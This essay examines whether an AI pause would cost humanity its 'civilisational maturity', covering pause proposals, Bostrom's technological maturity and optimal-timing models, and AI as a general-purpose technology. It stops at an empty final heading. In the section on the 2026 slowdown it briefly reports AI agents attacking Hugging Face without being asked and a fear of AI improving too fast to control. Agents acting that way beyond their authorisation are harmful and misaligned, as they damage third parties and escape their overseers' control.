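# What an AI pause would forgo, and what "civilisational maturity" could mean

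## What does a pause on AI have to do with the maturity of a civilisation?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several kinds of pause since 2023, and most of the debate is about safety, specifically whether developers can control the systems they build and whether more time would help them do it. A different objection to a pause concerns what humanity could become. It holds that a civilisation never grows up if it stops short of the most powerful technology within its reach. People who favour a pause can answer that it would postpone, or at most give up, a single technology, and that choosing to hold back may itself be mature.

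The two sides use "maturity" in different senses. The objectors mean something like full-grown power, while their opponents mean something closer to what people mean when they call a young adult mature, which has more to do with judgement than strength. Much of the dispute is about which sense, if either, is right for a whole civilisation. But some of it is about simpler questions, beginning with what exactly would stop and for how long.

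### Three kinds of pause

The proposals differ most in how the pause would end. A timed slowdown ends after a stated period. For example, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

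A conditional prohibition has no fixed end date. The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute published in October 2025. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Both conditions must hold, so the prohibition would continue if scientists agreed that a method was safe but the public still opposed it. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge when either condition is met, so nobody can say how long the prohibition would last.

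An indefinite ban has no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter was far too short. In his *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. An indefinite ban might last ten years or forever, so it is not necessarily permanent, though people often confuse the two. The fear that even a modest pause would become permanent is a separate matter.

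The scope of a pause matters as much as its length. The *Statement on Superintelligence* grants in its preamble that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, and the prohibition it calls for would still allow such tools. Yudkowsky's moratorium would cover any sufficiently large training run, whatever its purpose. Two pauses of equal length could therefore leave humanity with very different amounts of technology.

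### The slowdown of 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the people who have discussed AI in terms of maturity. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of the power that AI is about to give people. Its comparison with growing up is much older than the essay. In a line that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted, Amodei doubted whether our systems "possess the maturity to wield it". One remedy he offered then was to deny help to authoritarian rivals. China was several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and he saw no reason to help it catch up during what he called the critical period.

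In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States for tools to slow AI if the need arose, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and left unchecked it could advance too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a network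 of hijacked computers.

In the September essay, Amodei also argues that a slowdown made sense in 2026 but made little sense in 2023, when nobody could have used the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if it were spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions). To gain that time, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the access of an employee, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

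*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, the day after the essay appeared, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. He also said that some regulation was needed, without giving specifics, and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes a post from a day later in which Trump claimed that such a president was the only control AI needed, and that the country had one.

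A more formal response followed on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding". It sets out four layers of checks, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the work as finished. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so the accord is about AI in general, not specifically the superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit. The administration also took a small international step by setting up a hotline with China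 for reporting incidents.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last element would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

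Amodei announced some slowing at Anthropic too, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic also halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later models. No accident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

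All of this counts as an AI pause in the wide sense. It is mostly a timed slowdown, but parts of it are conditional. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and the proposed thresholds are entirely conditional. Amodei would reject the label. In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", using "pausing" in the narrower sense of halting work. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe the last of these.

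The argument depends heavily on that third ground, and critics doubt that it is strong enough. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it. On this reading, Amodei must believe that good operational practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards handle most of the problems of present systems, but thinks the best current standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. A reader who agrees with him will want something closer to a conditional prohibition than to a six-week delay.

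### Bostrom's technological maturity

None of these proposals establishes what a civilisation would lose by pausing. To describe that loss, the objectors can draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of technological maturity. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines a technologically mature civilisation as one whose capabilities give it a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum it could feasibly achieve. Nobody knows where that maximum lies, but Bostrom supposes that a civilisation near it could settle other star systems with self-replicating probes, rework human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run artificial superintelligent minds.

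In the same paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. He uses technological maturity to sort these risks into four classes, by where the disaster falls in relation to it.

| Class | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | What goes wrong |
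|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives but never gets there |
| Flawed realisation | Yes | It gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | It gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

Permanent stagnation is the class that matters most to the debate about a pause. It includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, a cycle of collapses and recoveries, and a plateau, where progress levels off above the present level but far below the maximum. Even a peaceful and prosperous world would fall into this class if it stayed on the plateau for ever, because it would never realise its potential.

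Flawed realisation also matters because Bostrom's definition of technological maturity covers only capability, meaning productivity and control over nature. It doesn't require people to govern themselves well, treat one another decently or know what to do with their power, so a civilisation can meet it in full and still be wretched. Bostrom's example is a future in which machines have replaced biological minds but lack consciousness. Such a world might be immensely rich and capable, with nobody to enjoy the riches. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe even though it would be technologically mature.

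### The argument in three steps

With Bostrom's term in hand, the objection to a pause becomes an argument:

1. An AI pause means that humanity never builds superintelligence.
2. Without superintelligence, humanity never reaches technological maturity.
3. Technological maturity is what civilisational maturity consists in.
4. Therefore, an AI pause means that humanity never becomes a mature civilisation.

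The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts premises 1–3 must accept 4. Premises 1 and 2 together imply permanent stagnation, and a person could oppose a pause on that ground alone. The argument concerns maturity only because of premise 3. Someone could deny any one of the three premises while accepting the other two.

The first premise, that a pause means superintelligence never comes, is false as stated. A timed slowdown is designed to end, and Amodei hopes for one of only a year or two. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it could also eventually be lifted. One can therefore believe that humanity needs superintelligence to mature, and that maturity is entirely a matter of technology, and still support a pause, because it may only delay superintelligence. To defend the premise, its supporters must either restrict it to bans that are never lifted or show that lesser pauses tend to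 become such bans.

The claim that technological maturity depends on superintelligence is different, since it concerns how technologies depend on each other. In one sense it is nearly trivial. If a civilisation at the maximum could build artificial superintelligent minds, then a civilisation that lacks this ability is not quite at the maximum. (A civilisation that has the ability and declines to use it is a harder case, since the definition refers to capabilities and not their use.) The more interesting claim is that without superintelligence, medicine, energy, spaceflight and other technologies would also stall well short of their limits. Someone might accept a permanent ban on superintelligence and deny this, holding that human researchers with narrower AI tools would eventually get close to those limits, perhaps after centuries. The benefits that Amodei describes do little to refute this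 view. In the September essay he suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in Part 2 he recalls joining the field because AI looked like the most effective way to accelerate biomedical research. These claims are about speed, and they leave open whether people could have reached the same cures more slowly without superintelligence.

The remaining claim is that civilisational maturity is the same thing as technological maturity. Bostrom does not make this claim. His paper is about catastrophes, and it uses "maturity" only in the phrase "technological maturity". No experiment could settle the question, because people disagree about what "maturity" should mean when applied to civilisations. On the capability view, it means only a civilisation's ability to do things such as produce, control nature, compute and destroy. On the broad view, it also requires something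 else, such as wisdom, self-government or restraint.

The argument works whether technological maturity is all there is to civilisational maturity or only a necessary part of it. Someone who holds the broad view can therefore accept the argument if they think a mature civilisation needs both wisdom and near-maximal power. To reject it, one must hold that a civilisation can be mature with much less than maximal power. Someone who holds the capability view can say this too, because they can define maturity entirely by capability and still set the bar well below the maximum, such as at the ability to feed everyone or to deflect an asteroid.

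Flawed realisation does not refute the capability view outright either. Its defenders can agree that a rich world of unconscious machines would be dreadful and still call it mature, just as a grown man can be wicked. But they cannot easily talk as Amodei did in January, when he questioned whether our systems have the maturity to wield a power that is about to arrive. He was treating the power and the maturity as separate things, so that humanity might acquire one without the other.

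## Would a pause delay advanced AI or end it?

Few people propose stopping AI permanently, but a pause could last longer than the people who start it intend. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The last is that a moratorium meant to be brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

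### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom suggests procrastination as one reason a pause might keep being extended. People often discount much more steeply over the near future than over the distant future, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. His example is a swimmer who decides to go in and then balks at the cold water. A government might likewise accept the risk of resuming AI development while the date is years off, then prefer to wait a little longer when it arrives. Repeated delay could also happen without any inconsistency. If the people with influence over the decision are neither very old nor very ill, a wait of some decades may suit them. By then, other people will have replaced them and will have their own reasons to wait.

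Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement as long as several developers could each go ahead alone. The risk of a pause becoming permanent therefore depends on who pauses. If the leading company slows down to use its lead for safety work, the pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly of this kind. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. The risk is greatest with a tightly enforced international prohibition, because development could not continue anywhere. A global version of the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would fall into this category.

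In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a probability of between 10% and 50% that society would legally restrict advanced AI, with no predictable end, for more than ten years beyond the date when an unregulated market would have spread it. Governments could ban it outright, regulate it so strictly that they never needed a formal ban, or extend a pause they had meant to be temporary, as Germany did after its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011.

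Barnett expects a temporary pause to be extended by default, because he sees no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. The system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. If the law required proof before development could resume, he doubts that developers could supply it within decades. A long pause is also more dangerous to end. If chips keep improving in the meantime, developers could train far more powerful models almost as soon as the pause ended, which researchers call compute overhang. Governments that expected this jump might decide not to end the pause. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for broad scientific consensus, a weaker requirement than proof, but scientists who share Barnett's doubts might withhold agreement for a very long time.

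But Barnett also thinks that enforcing an indefinite pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Using an estimate of the human brain's computation, he suggests that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost only about $1 million when he wrote. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, three or four halvings would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and small groups can discover them, so a lasting ban would also have to police research and publication. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Barnett compares this incentive to the one for becoming a tax haven, which is much smaller, yet governments have failed to eliminate tax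 havens.

These figures make a lasting pause look both frightening and unlikely. The ban becomes harder to enforce every year, while the reward for breaking it remains. Barnett accepts that one can read the argument either as a reason to think an indefinite pause infeasible or as a measure of how much harm it would do. On the first reading, it counts against the claim that a pause would end advanced AI. His probability doesn't support that claim either, since a restriction that ended after fifteen years could satisfy his definition. A world authority able to find every covert project and willing to keep looking for centuries would support it. Such an authority is conceivable, but far from anything the United States and China have discussed.

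A more recent argument does not rely on policing. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer hardware, and to growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment, so it would be hard to restart once it had stopped. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest.

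This could well happen. But AI went through winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and investors returned both times. On wolajacy's own account, Moore's law would also continue as long as civilisation kept advancing. At the historical rate that Barnett cites, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million after ten halvings, or twenty to thirty years. Developers would then no longer need the enormous investment that a pause might drive away. So the post makes a reasonable case that a short pause could turn into a delay of decades, but a much weaker one that humanity would never build superintelligence.

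### Reasons to expect a restart

Katja Grace has studied the risks of AI for many years. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), a list of quickly written opinions, she says there is a low risk that a pause would last an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will probably not forget about it. Refusing a pause for fear of what later generations would do with it also assumes that we are much better at deciding than they will be.

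Grace admits that the opposing view seems so odd to her that she may be missing something. One possibility is Bostrom's procrastination scenario, in which every generation remembers superintelligence but prefers to leave it to the next. Another is that later generations won't be free to change their minds, as her argument assumes, because an authority powerful enough to enforce a global ban might not let them. But both possibilities need special conditions, whereas the reasons for restarting (wealth, medicine, military advantage) would exist in almost any world that had paused.

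Even people who ask for very long pauses often want them to end. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But as Bostrom points out, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after people genetically engineered for very high intelligence have helped the world prepare. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, a wait of about fourteen years.

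Some advocates of a pause have no particular ending in mind. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) groups several of the AI Futures Project's plans together as an attempt to win a global pause, ideally lasting decades. He says people could use that time to research alignment or ways of raising human intelligence, or they could "fortify" the pause to last indefinitely. A treaty might look much the same in its early years whichever of these its supporters preferred. The intentions of the people who start a pause are therefore some evidence of how it will end, but they do not guarantee it.

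Long before the present debate, Bostrom offered a more general reason to expect a restart. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, though not necessarily through any particular invention. Funding decisions can change when a capability arrives. But as long as research in general continues, either somebody will find an indirect route to it or general progress will make the neglected direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

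Suppose governments banned large training runs for fifty years while neuroscience, mathematics and chip design carried on. By the end, a small team might be able to do what only the richest companies can do now. If the conjecture is true, such a ban would delay the capabilities that superintelligence would bring but wouldn't prevent humanity from getting them.

A collapse from which nobody recovered would violate the condition that development does not effectively cease, but an ordinary AI pause would come nowhere near doing so. If Barnett is right about enforcement, a ban meant to last for centuries would have to hold back computer hardware and the study of algorithms as well as AI. The more research it suppressed, the closer it would come to violating the condition.

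The conjecture may also be false. Bostrom allowed that some capabilities might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, and that people might never develop some important technology even though they could and research continued around it. A ban that every generation freely renewed would be an example of the second case. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that a pause would end, because a permanent pause would be a counterexample to it. It is better understood as a bet that no ban on one line of research can last for ever while the world keeps inventing things. The falling price of computation makes that a fairly good bet for AI.

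### What a delay costs people alive today

If a pause is likely to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, the loss from that delay depends on whose interests count. Only people who already exist matter on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, while an impersonal perspective also includes everyone who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting perspective.

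Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might develop treatments for ageing and disease that would save many of them. Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

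His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people have 40 years left to live on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

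(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

A person who cared only about their expected years of life should prefer an immediate launch to no launch if the chance of universal death were below about 97%. This figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33.3%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 66.7%.

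A choice between now and never leaves out the option that a pause is supposed to offer, which is to launch later at lower risk. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and suppose that safety research reduces this risk at a continuous rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

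*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. For example, if the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, the expression is about 1.07, and the best wait is eight months. If the initial risk is 50% instead, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the launch happens when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would save no more expected years of life than people would lose by waiting.

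Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are as follows:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
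| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In most of these cases, the best delay is short. A long delay adds little if safety research progresses quickly, because most of the work is soon done, or if it barely progresses at all. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. A delay to 2040 is close to the best choice in a few cases and much too long in most.

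The results depend heavily on the assumptions, however. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the distant centuries of extra life count for little, and caution becomes more attractive. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching. With an initial risk of 80% that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years, which for people alive today is as good as never. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, and in the 50% case launching at once is best again. So even if only living people count, a permanent ban can be the best choice, depending on numbers that nobody knows.

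Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test the system itself, and he expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for perhaps another year, and then more and more slowly. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to move fast until the system exists and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 is similar, but he thinks the most useful time has already begun.

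### Objections to the 97%

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He also doubts that its calculation reflects what living people want for themselves. He thinks the average person would not accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

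Bostrom anticipates part of this. He writes that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he includes a model in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. That model can explain why few people would bet their remaining years on a coin toss for twice as many. But his correction is mild. Applying it to the choice between now and never lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. Either ordinary people are much more cautious than the model assumes or, as seems more likely, they object to something other than the odds.

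Bostrom notes in a footnote to the paper that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would be expected to kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years each. On the simple model, this is slightly better than not launching, but hardly anyone would agree. The model adds up years of life without regard to who gets them or whether the people who die had any say, so Häggström's point about consent applies fully.

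The basic model also assumes that without superintelligence people will go on dying at the present rate. In Bostrom's example, if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, no more people would die during a fifty-year wait than would die in less than ten years at the present rate. People who believe that narrower AI and human researchers could make such progress should therefore be much more willing to pause.

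None of these objections shows that delay is harmless. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, and superintelligence might have saved some unknown share of them. That could be an excellent reason to oppose a ten-year pause, but it concerns the lives lost, not whether humanity ever becomes a mature civilisation. A civilisation that reached technological maturity in 2140 instead of 2130 would be no less mature, even though many people would have died without seeing it.

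### What a delay costs everyone who might ever live

The impersonal perspective gives a very different answer, and Bostrom himself made the classic argument for it. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) points out that the stars give off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives, so each year that humanity fails to settle them wastes some of that potential. One might expect a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, to conclude that technology must advance as fast as it can.

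Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all or most of it. He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

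A simplified version of the arithmetic shows where the number comes from. Suppose that the future could last *T* years, that its value is proportional to its length, and that humanity has a probability *P* of surviving to enjoy it. Going ahead now has an expected value of *P* × *T*. Waiting *d* years to gain one percentage point of safety has an expected value of (*P* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

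*d* = 0.01*T* / (*P* + 0.01).

If *T* is one billion years and *P* is 0.99, *d* is ten million years. If *P* is 0.5, *d* is nearly twenty million years. At the lower value of *d*, a ten-year pause would be worth it if it reduced existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

This argument has been very influential. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes it as the intellectual foundation of the view that threats to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight. But it depends on strong assumptions, and Barnett sets out four of them in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Twice the resources must be worth twice as much. Replacing the people who now exist with others must be no great loss. Well-being in the far future must count as much as well-being today. And the civilisation that spreads through space must be as valuable after a delay as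 it would have been without one.

Barnett finds the last of these especially weak. Over a million years, culture and biology would change our descendants in ways we cannot foresee, and we might think much less of what they built. People who worry that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future should also worry about this drift. This is a good objection to a million-year pause, but it has little force against a pause until 2040, when most of the people who agreed to the pause would still be alive.

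Waiting also exposes humanity to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances these risks against the danger of deploying superintelligence too early. According to Bostrom's summary, it is best to deploy when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If other causes had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, it would be worth waiting as long as safety was improving by more than 0.1% a year.

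The two perspectives disagree largely because they weigh the gains from safety research against different yearly hazards, and a smaller hazard justifies a longer wait. For people alive today, the hazard is their own death, which Bostrom puts at 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole, it is extinction or some other irreversible disaster, which almost everyone thinks is much less likely in any given year.

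Unlike a long delay, a permanent ban would lose the whole of the future that "Astronomical Waste" is concerned with, because humanity would stagnate forever. Someone who takes the impersonal view must therefore count the chance that a pause becomes permanent as an existential risk. Suppose a pause reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent. If both outcomes were equally bad, the pause would still reduce the overall risk by three points. If it instead reduced the chance of catastrophe by two points and had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it would do more harm than good.

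On the impersonal view, only a permanent pause would prevent humanity from reaching technological maturity, so the length of a pause matters far less than whether anyone can end it. A fifty-year treaty that its members could revise would be safer in this respect than a five-year ban enforced by an authority that nobody could remove.

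## Is AI one technology among many or the source of the others?

A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave chemists, engineers and doctors free to carry on with their work. The objection to a pause therefore depends on its second premise, that humanity never reaches technological maturity without superintelligence. If AI is one technology among many, a civilisation could forgo its most advanced forms and still come close to the maximum in every other technology. But if most other inventions would come from AI, a ban would prevent far more than superintelligence itself.

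### Pausing electricity in 1880

In another essay, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett argues that the loss would be of this larger kind. Advocates of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth, with AI as the one exception. Barnett thinks people will find this less and less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would make economies grow at least ten times faster. If so, AI would eventually drive most innovation and improvements in living standards. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress on most other technologies.

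Such models start from the fact that an economy needs both machines and workers, but investors can double only the number of machines within a few years. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to *K*^0.35 × *L*^0.65, where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* the amount of labour, so doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 27%. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and their owners can spend part of the proceeds on more machines. If each dollar's worth of machinery yields 40 cents of output a year after wear and tear, and the owners reinvest half, the economy grows by 20% a year.

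Barnett's conclusion is too strong, though. He says that stopping AI would shut off "the source of nearly all growth". If an economy would grow at 20% a year with improving AI and at 2% without it, AI would account for nine-tenths of its growth. But if that economy gave up AI, it would still grow at 2%, about what rich countries have managed over the past century. It would be far poorer than it could have been, but it wouldn't stagnate.

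An AI pause would also leave existing models in use. A pause in 2026 would be more like freezing the design of generators and motors in 1910 while electricians went on wiring factories and houses. A pause on electrical technology in 1880, when hardly anyone had electric light at home, would have meant doing without nearly everything electric.

A commenter beneath Barnett's post made a similar point about robots. They expected growth to accelerate to comfortably above 5% a year even if the basic intelligence of AI stopped rising at its 2027 level, because companies would keep adapting AI to robotics. They thought current models were already intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining problems were mostly ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. They added that rapid progress in general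 AI even gives robot makers a reason to wait a year or two for something better. The commenter predicted that robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027.

Barnett doubted that this would happen by 2030 with or without a pause. He also pointed out that most advocates of a pause propose limiting the supply of GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train their models. Robot makers need those chips too, partly because they generate much of their training data in simulations. He accepted that such a limit would slow robotics less than language models, because robotics is held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation.

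The growth model helps explain why the timing and scope of a pause matter so much. Growth takes off once machines can do most of what workers do, even if the machines become no more intelligent afterwards. A pause just before that point would keep the economy growing at its old rate, while one just after it might sacrifice much less growth, because companies could keep building the same machines, but only if the rules let them have the chips.

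Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, reject the comparison with electricity. They call it a category error to lump all technologies together regardless of their effects, and think superintelligence has more in common with nuclear weapons, or with a competing species, than with the steam engine. They may be right about the danger, but this doesn't answer Barnett's point about growth, because a technology can be uniquely dangerous and still be the one that most others will depend on.

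### A method of invention

Economists describe electricity as a general-purpose technology, an idea that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed in 1995. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) gives three criteria for such a technology: many sectors use it, it prompts further invention in those sectors, and it improves rapidly itself. The electric motor, for example, changed factories, farms, shops and house building. Progress in a general-purpose technology also reinforces itself. Better motors encourage people to invent machines that use them, and demand for those machines encourages people to make better motors. An AI pause would break this loop by stopping AI itself from improving.

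But the benefits of such a technology arrive late. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg model an economy in which each new general-purpose technology pays off only after people have invested in enough things that work with it. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall in the first phase, and sustained growth begins only in the second. If AI follows this pattern, most of the benefit of today's models is still to come, and a pause on building better ones would not prevent it.

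Cockburn and colleagues think AI may also be an "invention of a method of inventing", a rarer kind of technology that the economist Zvi Griliches described in 1957 when writing about hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridisation gave breeders a way to produce new varieties for many different places, rather than just one better variety. The chapter also gives the example of optical lenses, which were used directly in spectacles. In microscopes and telescopes, they let scientists see things nobody had seen before, which created whole fields of research.

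A method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Mice genetically engineered to develop cancer transformed medical research but are of no use to an aerospace company. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that learn from data, may be both. They counted scientific papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that research on learning systems shifted markedly towards applications after 2009. They expected much less of robotics, which can replace labour but has little potential to change how people invent.

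It is hard to dismiss AI as just one technology. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* answers fears about stopping AI by pointing out that when societies held back one industry in the past, other industries kept growth and innovation going. But if other industries rely on AI for their own discoveries, holding back AI slows them too.

However, the premise is about superintelligence, not AI in general. The leading example in Cockburn and colleagues' chapter is Atomwise, a start-up whose neural networks predicted how candidate drug molecules would behave. No approved drug had yet come from such methods, but they illustrated a new way to search for drugs. The software didn't need to know any history or be able to run a company. A tool can change a science even if it needs a person to use it, as the microscope changed biology. One can therefore accept that AI is a method of invention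 and ban only AI that would invent by itself.

### Keeping the tools

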